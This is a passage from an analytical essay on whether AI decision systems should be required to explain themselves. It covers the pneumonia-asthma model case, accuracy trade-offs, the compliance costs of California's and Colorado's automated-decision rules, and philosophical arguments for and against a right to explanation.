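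### The pneumonia model

A model can be dangerous even when its accuracy figure is correct. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, funded to reduce American healthcare costs, that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system, made of readable if-then rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

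The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without that treatment, which would have put them at much higher risk.

No test on past patients could have revealed this, because those asthmatics had received the treatment. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on the test data if it learns the rule. The same model would suit a health insurer, which only needs to predict who will die under existing care, but it is unsafe for choosing that care. In the terms of Hinton's question, using the model to choose care would itself have caused the silent fall.

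The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed removing. The networks might, for example, have rated pregnant women as safe to send home because those women had also received extra care. They chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. That model had learned the asthma pattern as well, but they could correct it by changing a single weight. On one dataset, logistic regression performed considerably worse than the networks, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.86.

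AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tested additive models on another of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. They also tried to predict which patients a large hospital would readmit within 30 days.

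| Model | Pneumonia deaths (AUC) | Readmission (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models matched or beat the two black boxes, random forests and boosted trees. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. The choice of interpretable model therefore matters a great deal. Comparing a neural network only with logistic regression would have shown a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but most of it disappeared once a better interpretable model was available.

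The additive model found the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, probably for the same reason. The old rule-based system had missed both. Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease without anyone knowing. A doctor can remove such a pattern from the additive model by flattening one curve, without retraining the model.

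The readmission model is harder to call readable because it has more than 4,000 curves and heat maps, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Caruana and colleagues reply that usually fewer than 100 of them matter for any one patient, and that sorting them by importance shows a doctor the main ones. This is still much more to read than the five lines of a scorecard. Some of the accuracy gained by interpretable models comes from counting larger, less readable models as interpretable.

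Shen would say that nobody needed an interpretable model to find the asthma problem, and in principle that is right. An auditor could switch asthma on and off in a patient's record and watch the neural network's prediction change. With 46 inputs, testing each one is easy, and there are only 1,035 pairs. But a person still has to recognise that the result makes no medical sense. The case supports making developers look for such patterns before a hospital uses a model, whether by reading the model or by testing its predictions. It doesn't show that the hospital must use an interpretable model or that patients need an explanation.

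### Images and free text

Tables suit interpretable models because each column already means something. A 224-by-224 photograph has about 50,000 pixels, and none of them means anything on its own, so a scorecard of pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that neural networks greatly improved accuracy on images and sound, where the choice of algorithm affects performance far more than it does on tables.

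Rudin still thinks some interpretability is possible. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built an image network whose last stage compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation, not added afterwards. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

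They are only partly readable, though. A person can see which two heads the network matched, but the earlier layers that computed their similarity are still opaque. The match might be based on the shape of the beak or on the lighting. A duty to provide this kind of explanation would reduce accuracy only slightly on such tasks, but requiring that a person be able to follow the whole calculation would rule out every competitive image model.

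The difference in accuracy between interpretable models and others is greatest for free text. A bank could reduce a loan application to ten columns and lose little information, but reducing a patient's account of their symptoms that way would lose more. No scorecard can process a doctor's notes, choose the next question and suggest a diagnosis. A law that allowed only interpretable models would ban the systems that can do this, along with any accuracy they add.

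### How much could be at stake in diagnosis

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which uses language models, gives some idea of how much accuracy is at stake. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* in which the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

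The new study addresses one criticism of an earlier version. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system diagnosed up to 85% of such cases. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the 21 physicians in the comparison, who scored 20%, had worked without textbooks or colleagues. In the 2026 study, the physicians could use reference materials, and the system still did more than twice as well on the hard cases.

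In a simulated case, someone has already decided which facts belong in the file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. Journals tend to publish unusual cases with confirmed answers, so success on them is weak evidence of how often a system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a cold. The scores also don't measure whether patients would live longer or how well physicians would do with the system's help.

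Performance in a real clinic could therefore be much lower. If the system's accuracy halved while the physicians' stayed the same, it would still be slightly ahead on the hard cases (about 41% against 36%) but behind on the typical ones (40% against 47%). Another *Science* study, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that a different model, OpenAI's o1, outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases. The summary recommends treating such models as an aid to physicians until trials have followed patients forward in time.

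The 47-point gap is what patients could lose if a law kept MAI-DxO out of hospitals and left them with an unaided generalist. A duty to explain would not itself cause that loss. MAI-DxO could write out reasons for each diagnosis without becoming less accurate, though those reasons might not reflect how it reached the diagnosis. A duty to test the system on real patients and publish its error rates would not reduce its accuracy either.

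### Accuracy on paper and in the clinic

Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable medical AI even where it is less accurate, because patients benefit only if doctors use an AI's output well. Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time, but doctors distrust it and follow it in only half their cases. If they are right 80% of the time when they decide alone, they will be right 85% of the time overall. With an interpretable model that is right 88% of the time and that they follow in 90% of cases, they will be right 87.2% of the time.

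Some doctors also want something other than the most accurate answer. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. One of the latter group said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate" for that.

The argument is sound, but it depends on doctors using readable models more, or using them better, and there is little evidence that they do. In the apartment-price experiment, people who could see a model's formula were worse at catching its obvious errors. Patients may not prefer readable models either. Hatherley and colleagues mention a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. A hospital choosing between the two models could try both with its own doctors to see whether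 the less accurate one leads to more correct diagnoses.

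## What does compliance cost, and who pays?

A bank that adds a SHAP chart to its refusal letters keeps its model's accuracy, but somebody has to build the chart, check it, and deal with the applicants who write back. Critics of mandatory explanation often quote a single large figure for "compliance", which combines costs that fall on different people:

| Cost | Who pays first | Who may pay in the end |
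|---|---|---|
| Building and checking explanations | The provider, or a deployer that built its own model | Customers, through higher prices |
| Keeping records | Provider and deployer | Customers |
| Answering requests | Deployer | Customers, including those who never ask |
| Delaying or cancelling a system | Provider and deployer, in lost business | People the system would have served better |
| Exposing secrets | Provider | Honest applicants, if fraud rises |

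### California's estimate

California has published unusually detailed official cost estimates, but they cover a package of privacy rules, most of which have nothing to do with explanation. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, written for the state's privacy agency, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the original package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year, including $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits and $835 million for the rules on automated decisions.

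The $835 million is little more than an informed guess. Behnke and colleagues assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per business. They did not know how many businesses the rules would affect, so they tried 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 that California's privacy act covers, and averaged the results. The same assumptions give totals ranging from $286 million to $1.7 billion.

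Only part of that money would pay for explanations. The original rules required businesses to test certain identification and profiling systems, notify people before using automated decision-making, let them opt out, and tell them on request how the system had handled their data. Only the notices and the answers to requests are explanations. Behnke and colleagues did not estimate the costs of these two duties separately, but judged each to be cheaper than either the testing or the opt-outs. Together they would therefore cost less than half of the $835 million, or under 12% of the package's first-year cost.

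In 2025 the agency limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) gives the new estimates. The 2024 figures for automated decisions in this table follow from the assessment's first-year and later costs:

| | Original rules (2024) | Narrowed rules (2025) |
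|---|---|---|
| Ten-year cost of the whole package | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules | $2.0–3.1 billion | $448 million |
| Businesses subject to those rules | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| Ten-year cost of those rules per business | $64,000–101,000 | $86,000 |

The saving on automated decisions came almost entirely from exempting businesses, since the cost for each business still covered hardly changed. That cost probably should have fallen, because the agency had also deleted the testing requirement, one of the two most expensive parts. But the agency's account of the savings includes no reduction in working hours for automated decisions.

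If opt-outs still cost more than either of the explanation duties, those duties account for at most two thirds of the $448 million, or about $300 million over ten years. That works out to at most about $5,700 a year for each business, a very small expense for a company with $28 million in revenue, which is roughly the level at which California's privacy act applies automatically.

Part of the saving comes from no longer giving some people an explanation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) objected that the narrower definition left out many harmful uses, and wanted the rules to cover systems that only assist a human. A business can now avoid the rules by having a trained employee who has the authority to change the result review each case. At $10 a review, this is cheaper than complying for any business that makes fewer than about 860 such decisions a year.

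### Whose numbers?

The agency's final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a typical business will pay $6,058 to $65,312 initially and $20,431 a year after that. Those figures cover the whole package, and most of the cost comes from cybersecurity audits, so critics who quote them against explanation duties overstate what those duties cost. The statement lists the cost that businesses will pass on to individuals as "Unknown".

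Supporters could make the same mistake with the benefits. On the form, the agency estimates benefits of $282 billion over ten years, all from expected reductions in cybercrime. It did not put a value on explanations. The agency also had an interest in getting its rules adopted, and its estimate rose from $186 billion to $282 billion after it weakened the rules.

Business groups had the opposite interest. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, a campaign page from the state's chamber of commerce, cites the agency's own study for a ten-year cost of $14 billion, but the agency's total for the original rules was $9.7 billion. In a report for the chamber, Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024) argued that the state had understated the costs and overstated the savings. The state's association of estate agents predicted, in comments published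 by the agency, that consumers would inevitably bear the costs.

The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, warned that businesses might abandon automated decision-making. The official estimate of direct costs, mainly labour, does not cover this possibility. If a lender's new model would approve an additional 500 reliable borrowers a month, a six-month delay would mean that 3,000 people missed out on loans without knowing it. But the warning was a prediction about a whole package of rules, and adding a human reviewer would often be cheaper than giving up the software.

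### The argument over Colorado's rules

Colorado's act could be harder on small organisations. It has no exemption for small businesses and also applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. A charity that uses software to choose tenants could face much the same fixed costs as a national landlord, but spread over far fewer decisions.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections for a public hearing on 26 October 2026. The Chamber, which represents businesses, was responding to the 6 October draft, so its objections apply to the final rules only where the draft's wording is unchanged.

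One objection is to the draft's requirement that deployers name each source of personal data, including data brokers, schools and employers. The draft also presumed that deployers knew where their vendors' data came from. Crenshaw called this infeasible for businesses with many suppliers and proposed naming only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies". That would shift the work to applicants, who would have to find out which company supplied a record before asking it for a correction. Wrong data is also the error that applicants have the best chance of proving. Crenshaw's fallback, naming only the source that supplied the deployer directly, is more reasonable because the applicant could then ask that source where it got the data.

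The draft also entitled people to see the final score or ranking a system gave them. Crenshaw argued that a score could help someone work out the model's logic, and wanted businesses to disclose the categories of data behind the score instead. But in the Austrian case, CK could doubt the credit agency's account only because she had seen her score. A list of data categories would not have revealed the conflict. Federal law already requires American lenders to disclose a credit score they relied on to refuse someone, and lenders still use credit scores.

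Crenshaw's stronger complaint was that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost. The state can produce one, since its attorney general published a cost-benefit analysis for earlier privacy rules in January 2023 (cited in California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). Without an equivalent for the new rules, nobody can say whether compliance would cost a small deployer $500 or $50,000.

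The draft also left little time to comply. It kept the start date of 1 January 2027, and the Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", a policy that would not bind a later attorney general. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology and banking groups also complained about the timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws.

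The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the draft as a step forward but thought it too weak. They said deployers could use several of its provisions to evade responsibility.

The state had already made concessions to business. In August it had proposed two tests for whether a system influences a decision enough for the act to apply. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) expected the second test to make the act easier for businesses to avoid, and the October draft adopted it with the Chamber's support. The draft also gave people no right to correct scores and predictions. However, it presumed that a system had influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw the system's output and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw objected that this would catch reviewers who had reached the same conclusion independently. It would, but businesses could rebut the presumption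 with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, a reviewer who approved every output could keep a system outside the law.

### Explaining somebody else's model

A deployer may be unable to explain a decision even when it wants to. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes a typical decision as the product of a chain of models, data sources and business rules that several companies control. The deployer's logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but they may omit the model's version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved and the score threshold for a refusal.

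A bank can check a counterfactual by rerunning its network only if it still has access to the network that made the decision. Suppose a vendor updates its model in June and an applicant then challenges a refusal from April. Rerunning the application would show the June model's decision, which might differ. To reproduce the April decision, someone must have kept the old model and its settings.

The vendor can usually prepare the documentation and testing tools most cheaply. If the work costs $500,000, a vendor with 1,000 customers can recover that by charging each one $500. If every customer had to do the same work alone, the total would be $500 million, and most could not do it without the vendor's cooperation.

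Lawmakers have partly recognised this. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) confirms that developers must give deployers documentation. California's original proposal required service providers to help businesses answer requests for access. But the state narrowed a separate duty on vendors to supply facts for risk assessments, so that it covers only facts the vendor already has and the customer needs. A duty to hand over existing documents does not help if the vendor never recorded the threshold. A small lender also has little power to negotiate for better records, so the law would have to specify what the vendor keeps and for how long.

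### What financial supervisors accept

If financial supervisors insist that a bank fully explain every model, the bank may keep an older model that predicts losses less well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, would therefore tolerate some hard-to-explain models, subject to limits such as a floor on the capital requirements those models calculate.

Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Suppose an opaque model calculates that £4 million is enough for a group of loans, while the regulator's standard formula gives £10 million. If the regulator set a floor at 72.5% of the formula's result, the percentage the international Basel standards use for banks' own models, the bank would have to hold £7.25 million. The floor limits the damage if the model is wrong for reasons nobody understands. The bank bears the cost of holding the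 extra £3.25 million, and borrowers may pay through higher interest rates.

This works because the supervisor mainly cares whether the bank can survive its losses. It doesn't help an applicant whom the same model wrongly refuses. Supervisors can therefore reasonably accept an opaque model for managing a bank's risks while consumer law still requires specific reasons for refusing a loan.

Supervision also costs money. California expected its privacy agency to spend $129,035 a year on complaints and filings under the entire package, including half of one analyst's time. An agency with that budget could test very few models itself, so it would have to rely largely on what businesses told it.

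### Gaming, secrets and privacy

Critics also argue that applicants who know how a score works will manipulate it. Whether this does harm depends on what they change. Applicants who pay off debts to pass have usually become safer borrowers, so the lender loses nothing. But if applicants learn that the model penalises capital letters, they can switch to lower case without becoming more likely to repay. The rule then stops predicting default, and the lender may have to charge everyone more.

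The objection is therefore strongest against explaining signals that are easy to fake, which are often the hardest to justify to an applicant. FICO has long published the broad weights behind its credit scores, and lenders still use the scores. But a criminal who learns which payments trigger a fraud check can avoid making them. California's *Final Statement of Reasons* confirms that businesses may leave out trade secrets and certain information about security, fraud prevention and safety. This exemption protects fraud detection, but a business could stretch it to cover an ordinary credit decision unless someone checks its claim.

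How easily people can work out a model from its scores depends on the model and on how many scores they collect. A scorecard that adds ten weighted inputs to a base score has eleven unknown numbers, so eleven applicants with sufficiently different data could pool their exact scores and solve for all of them. A neural network with thousands of weights would take far more scores, and one refused applicant receives only one. Limiting repeated requests removes much of this risk. EU law also already allows a regulator or court to examine a secret without publishing it.

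Explanations can also expose other people's data. If a bank explains a refusal by describing the most similar applicant it approved, a neighbour in a small town might recognise that person. The bank can avoid this by using invented examples. Someone who can query a model many times may also be able to infer whether a particular person's record was in its training data, which is a reason to limit how often people can query it. A letter that gives the applicant's own late payments as the reason for refusal carries much less risk, so there is little reason to withhold it on privacy grounds.

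### The cost of mistakes that nobody finds

None of the official figures includes what people lose when a wrong refusal stands. The upper estimate for California's explanation duties is $300 million over ten years. If a wrong decision costs its victim $1,000 on average, the duties would cover that cost by helping to correct 300,000 decisions, or about six a year for each of the 5,233 businesses. If the average loss is $10,000, as it could easily be when someone misses out on a job, one correction per business every 21 months would be enough.

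Nobody knows whether explanations help applicants find mistakes, and some applicants would have found the mistakes anyway by checking their records. People also don't appeal loans that a bank should have refused, so letters to applicants don't correct those errors.

On the other hand, one successful challenge can help many people. If an applicant finds that a faulty data import has doubled the number of late payments in her file, the bank may discover the same fault in 2,000 other files. The bank benefits too, because it has been turning away customers who would have repaid. But if it corrects only her file, it will still judge the other 2,000 applicants on false records.

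## Are people owed reasons that human experts often cannot give?

The burden of explaining decisions matters less if people have a right to an explanation. But people have always made important decisions about each other without being able to say exactly how. A loan officer might sincerely say he rejected an applicant because of her debts when her scruffy shirt made the difference. Some philosophers conclude that a bank should not have to explain its neural network any better than its staff can explain their own decisions. Others think applicants have a right to reasons even if giving them never leads to a corrected decision.

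### The charge of a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that some proposals hold machines to a standard that no person could meet. It supports a legal right to explanation but objects to demands for an account of a model's inner workings. For example, a UK House of Lords committee said in 2018 that nobody should use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks.

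Nobody can give such an explanation of a human decision. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, although most of them do their best to be impartial. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search past cases for a justification. A sentencing judge can say how much weight they gave each factor, but not what mental process produced those weights. Appeals don't supply the missing explanation, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

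Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms than about human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that behaviour can be explained by physics, by how a system's parts work together, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house. A list of her brain states would be more complete but less useful. Similarly, a refused applicant needs to know which factors counted and how much, or what would have changed the result. Feature attributions and counterfactuals are meant to provide this information.

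Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

The first premise assumes that explanations of a model are about as faithful as people's explanations of themselves. Zerilli and colleagues review plenty of evidence that people misreport their reasons, but they don't measure how often attributions misrepresent how a model reached its output.

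Even if both premises are true, they don't count against most existing duties to explain. Regulation B, for example, imposes the same duty on a lender whether a loan officer or a neural network refused the loan. The argument has more force against a law that would ban any model whose workings nobody can follow.

Zerilli and colleagues also think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators should then get it to perform as well as it can. This exception could become important, but they did not extend it to explanations because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that AI could be more transparent than people.

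### Questioning people and blaming them

Patients can question their doctor. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) list what they might reasonably ask, such as why the doctor followed the AI's advice, or why a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis. Doctors reach a diagnosis by comparing possible causes of the symptoms, so they can say why they suspect pneumonia rather than heart failure. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can all explain single cases, so Ploug and Holm go too far when they argue that explanation methods mostly report which features matter to a model in general. But none of these methods would explain why the neighbour's diagnosis was different unless someone thought to compare the two cases.

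A language model can now answer all these questions fluently, though its answers, like the doctor's, may not be true. Perhaps the main benefit of questioning a person is that they can change their mind. A loan officer, for example, can consider a new job contract even if the network has no input for it. This is a good reason to let applicants talk to a person, but it doesn't show that anyone has to explain the network to them.

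A model is in one respect easier to test than a human expert. A bank can change the postcode on a loan application and rerun the model as often as it likes, but a loan officer shown the same file with a different postcode would probably remember the first one.

Unlike software, people who decide badly can also lose their jobs or go to prison. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to counteract bad motives, and a machine without motives doesn't need them. This reply ignores the motives of the people who build and use the machine. A provider may have rushed its model out to beat a competitor, or a bank may have ignored warnings about it. To decide who is to blame, an investigator needs to know whether the fault lay in the data, the model or the way the bank used it. That justifies keeping detailed records for investigators, though not necessarily sending them to applicants.

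Institutions also use committees, whose members have to justify their views to each other. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this guarantees good justifications. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue when given a reason, even "because I have to make copies". They admit that this setting differs from a high-level public committee. The experiment is a better warning about automated letters, which people might also accept simply because they contain reasons.

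### One mistake, many victims

Zerilli and colleagues argue that a decision that affects more people deserves more scrutiny, whether a person or a model makes it. A biased model can harm millions of people, far more than a biased loan officer can, but they point out that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country.

This deals with the size of the harm, but not with the fact that everyone who uses the model makes the same mistakes. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse 0.1% of reliable applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), which leaves about 100 out of 100,000 without a loan. If they use the same model and the same data, all three will refuse the same 10%, which leaves 10,000 without a loan.

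Three lenders that followed the same rulebook would cause the same problem, so Zerilli and colleagues can still argue that the rule should depend on the danger, not on whether a machine decides. One model is also easier to test than hundreds of loan officers, and easier to correct for everyone at once. The risk of repeated mistakes is therefore a stronger argument for testing models than for explaining every refusal, although one applicant's explanation may occasionally reveal a fault that affects thousands.

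### Is a machine opaque in the same way as a person?

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that software has more potential to be transparent than a brain does, because engineers can examine and change it far more easily. Zerilli and colleagues had not come across this argument.

Günther and Kasirzadeh give the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the angle of the plane, and the control software pushed the nose down. The engineers most needed to know that a single faulty sensor could bring the plane down. An everyday explanation, such as that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, leaves this out. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people choose how to design software, so they are more responsible for what it does than for what other people do. They conclude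 that software should meet a higher standard by default, unless the drawbacks would be too great, for instance if this blocked a breakthrough.

The weak point is the assumption that a system that can be inspected can also be explained. The plane's control software was not a neural network, and investigators could trace the crash to a design choice. But a bank can inspect every weight in its neural network and still not know why it refused an applicant. The crash is a reason to record design choices for engineers and regulators. Passengers would gain little from an explanation of the software, and the same may be true of applicants.

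Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns models whose outputs cannot be accurately explained in ordinary terms. An image network might recognise dogs using a quantity that combines the seventh power of one pixel's value with the cube root of another's. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity. Any everyday explanation of the network would be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that such models need technical explanations rather than everyday ones.

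But the technical explanation would be the formula itself, which doesn't help anyone judge whether to trust the answer. If a model has no reasons that a person could understand, it can't meet a higher standard of explanation, and regulators have to either ban it or rely on other evidence. The argument is also weaker for loans. People understand debts and late payments, and a bank can test whether changing them would change the decision without knowing how the network represents them.

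Hill disputes the second premise of the double-standard argument, arguing that human opacity is less dangerous than machine opacity. Human thinking evolved slowly and works much the same way in everyone, so people know roughly how it goes wrong. AI systems change quickly and differ greatly from one another. Racist officials are racist in predictable ways, but a model may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do.

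This is a good reason not to trust a machine merely because it gives human-sounding reasons, but a weaker one for demanding more such reasons, since Hill warns that plausible reasons can disguise what a system is doing. Hill would judge decision-makers by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are, and some AI systems might do well by that standard. A bank that left its network unchanged and tested it for years could know more about how the network behaves than about how a new loan officer does.

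### Medicines that nobody could explain

London's 2019 comparison between AI and medicines starts from how doctors work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died more often than people who took neither.

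London's argument has three premises:

1. When people understand the causes of something poorly, careful tests are a better guide than theories.
2. Medicine is largely in this position, unlike bridge-building, where engineers can calculate the loads.
3. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it exposes patients to avoidable harm.

Doctors should therefore prefer the more accurate model, provided tests have established its accuracy. Hinton's example of a black-box surgeon is appealing for much the same reason.

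The comparison is less convincing once we separate how a treatment works from why a doctor chose it. Even if nobody knows how lithium works, a psychiatrist can still explain why a particular patient should take it: the patient has bipolar disorder, trials have shown that lithium helps people with the disorder, and the patient's kidneys are healthy enough. A black box that recommends lithium may hide these reasons too. London partly anticipates this objection by pointing out that doctors often adapt treatments to a patient's age or other illnesses, using judgement they could not fully explain.

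London's argument also depends on its premise about testing, so it doesn't cover a model that developers have tested only on past records. Doctors trust lithium because trials showed that people who took it did better. The equivalent for AI would be a trial showing that patients did better when their doctors followed the model's advice. Such evidence is rare. Few of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics.

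The argument from medical trials is hard to extend to lending or criminal justice. A trial needs an agreed measure of success, which medicine has because patients and doctors both want the patient to recover. A bank and a loan applicant may not agree on one, since the bank wants to be repaid and the applicant wants the loan. Proof that a model predicts default well may satisfy the bank, but it doesn't show the applicant whether the bank used a lawful reason.

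### Explaining the decision or the tool

Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that decisions need explaining, rather than the tools people use to make them. The same image network might sort holiday photographs, where nobody cares about an explanation, or choose patients for surgery, where an explanation matters a great deal. A law that required every neural network to be explainable would therefore be misdirected.

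Robbins also sees a problem with requiring explanations of important decisions. An explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. If people have a list of acceptable reasons, they could write them into an ordinary program and might not need machine learning. Without such a list, they can't use the explanation to judge the decision.

The catch is less serious than it looks, because people can know which reasons should count without knowing how much each should count. A bank may be sure that debts and late payments are fair grounds for refusal and that race is not, but still need data from thousands of past loans to decide how many points to deduct for a late payment. Machine learning can set those points, as it did for Rudin's scorecards. People can also recognise a bad reason that they never thought to list. Caruana and colleagues could see that something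 was wrong when asthma counted as protection against pneumonia, even though nobody had ruled that out in advance.

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who demand interpretability usually want something else, which they can get more directly. If they want to be justified in believing an AI's output, evidence that the AI is reliable is enough. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can compare outcomes across groups and correct the model. If a doctor disagrees with an AI's output, Krishnan suggests the doctor can resolve the conflict by knowing which features the AI used.

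Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, doubts the last of these answers, because in experiments, showing people how much each feature mattered did little or nothing to improve their decisions. The answer about discrimination works for regulators, who can see everyone's outcomes, but it doesn't help one person find out whether they were refused because of their race. Krishnan's conclusion would also fail if it overlooked a purpose that only explanations can serve.

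### Would a perfect lender still owe people reasons?

If a lender never made a mistake, challenging its refusals would be pointless, and explaining them would not improve its decisions. But applicants might still want to know how to qualify for a loan, and some would feel insulted if the lender told them nothing.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a right that could apply even here. A right, in this account, limits what decision-makers may do, and it needs to meet three conditions:

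- It protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat.
- It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
- Its costs are tolerable, in the sense that nobody could reasonably reject it.

Vredenburgh calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to stand up for oneself with enough information to do it well. People need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, have some say in the rules, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The interest is especially strong when people can't realistically avoid an institution because it coerces them or controls goods such as jobs and credit. The people who run such institutions have power over others and often know things that those others don't.

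In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a system called IMPACT to evaluate its schoolteachers. It included a complex, proprietary model, and teachers fired because of its results could find nobody to explain why. They could not have known how to keep their jobs, and afterwards they did not know what to dispute.

Vredenburgh's argument avoids the charge of a double standard because it applies to any opaque institution, including one run entirely by people. Zerilli and colleagues could accept it and add only that the duty to explain should be the same for people and machines.

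The condition most open to doubt is that explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives. The teachers might have been better served by a union representative with access to the model, or by a hearing where someone could reverse the decision. Karlan and Kugelberg's case against a general right to explanation rests partly on this point. A useless explanation would not meet Vredenburgh's conditions, because it would not help people stand up for themselves. The right therefore requires that people gain a real ability to act, whether or not decisions improve.

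Vredenburgh's proposal takes some account of this, and it is quite different from sending each applicant a SHAP chart. Decision-makers would explain the rules and what justifies them, and experts would help people, free of charge, to understand what tends to cause particular outcomes across the population.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* (2024) emphasises that explanations help people plan. A teenager who knows that a college considers maths grades and community service can work on both, which is valuable even if the college never makes a mistake. The post concludes that nobody should use an AI system that can't be explained for high-stakes decisions. But the teenager needs to know the college's criteria years before applying. A published list would meet that need, whereas an explanation of a refusal would come too late for that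 application. Buijsman similarly thinks that information about a system's goals, performance and biases would let people object to the system as a whole, but would leave them poorly equipped to challenge a single decision.

Other philosophers base the right on something other than self-advocacy. Buijsman summarises three of their arguments:

| Philosopher | What the explanation protects | Main difficulty |
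|---|---|---|
| Lazar (2024) | Democratic legitimacy, because those who use AI gain power over others and must exercise it by proper procedures | Explaining the system to the public might be enough |
| Vaassen (2022) | Autonomy, because people need to know how decisions work to shape their own lives | Published rules might be enough |
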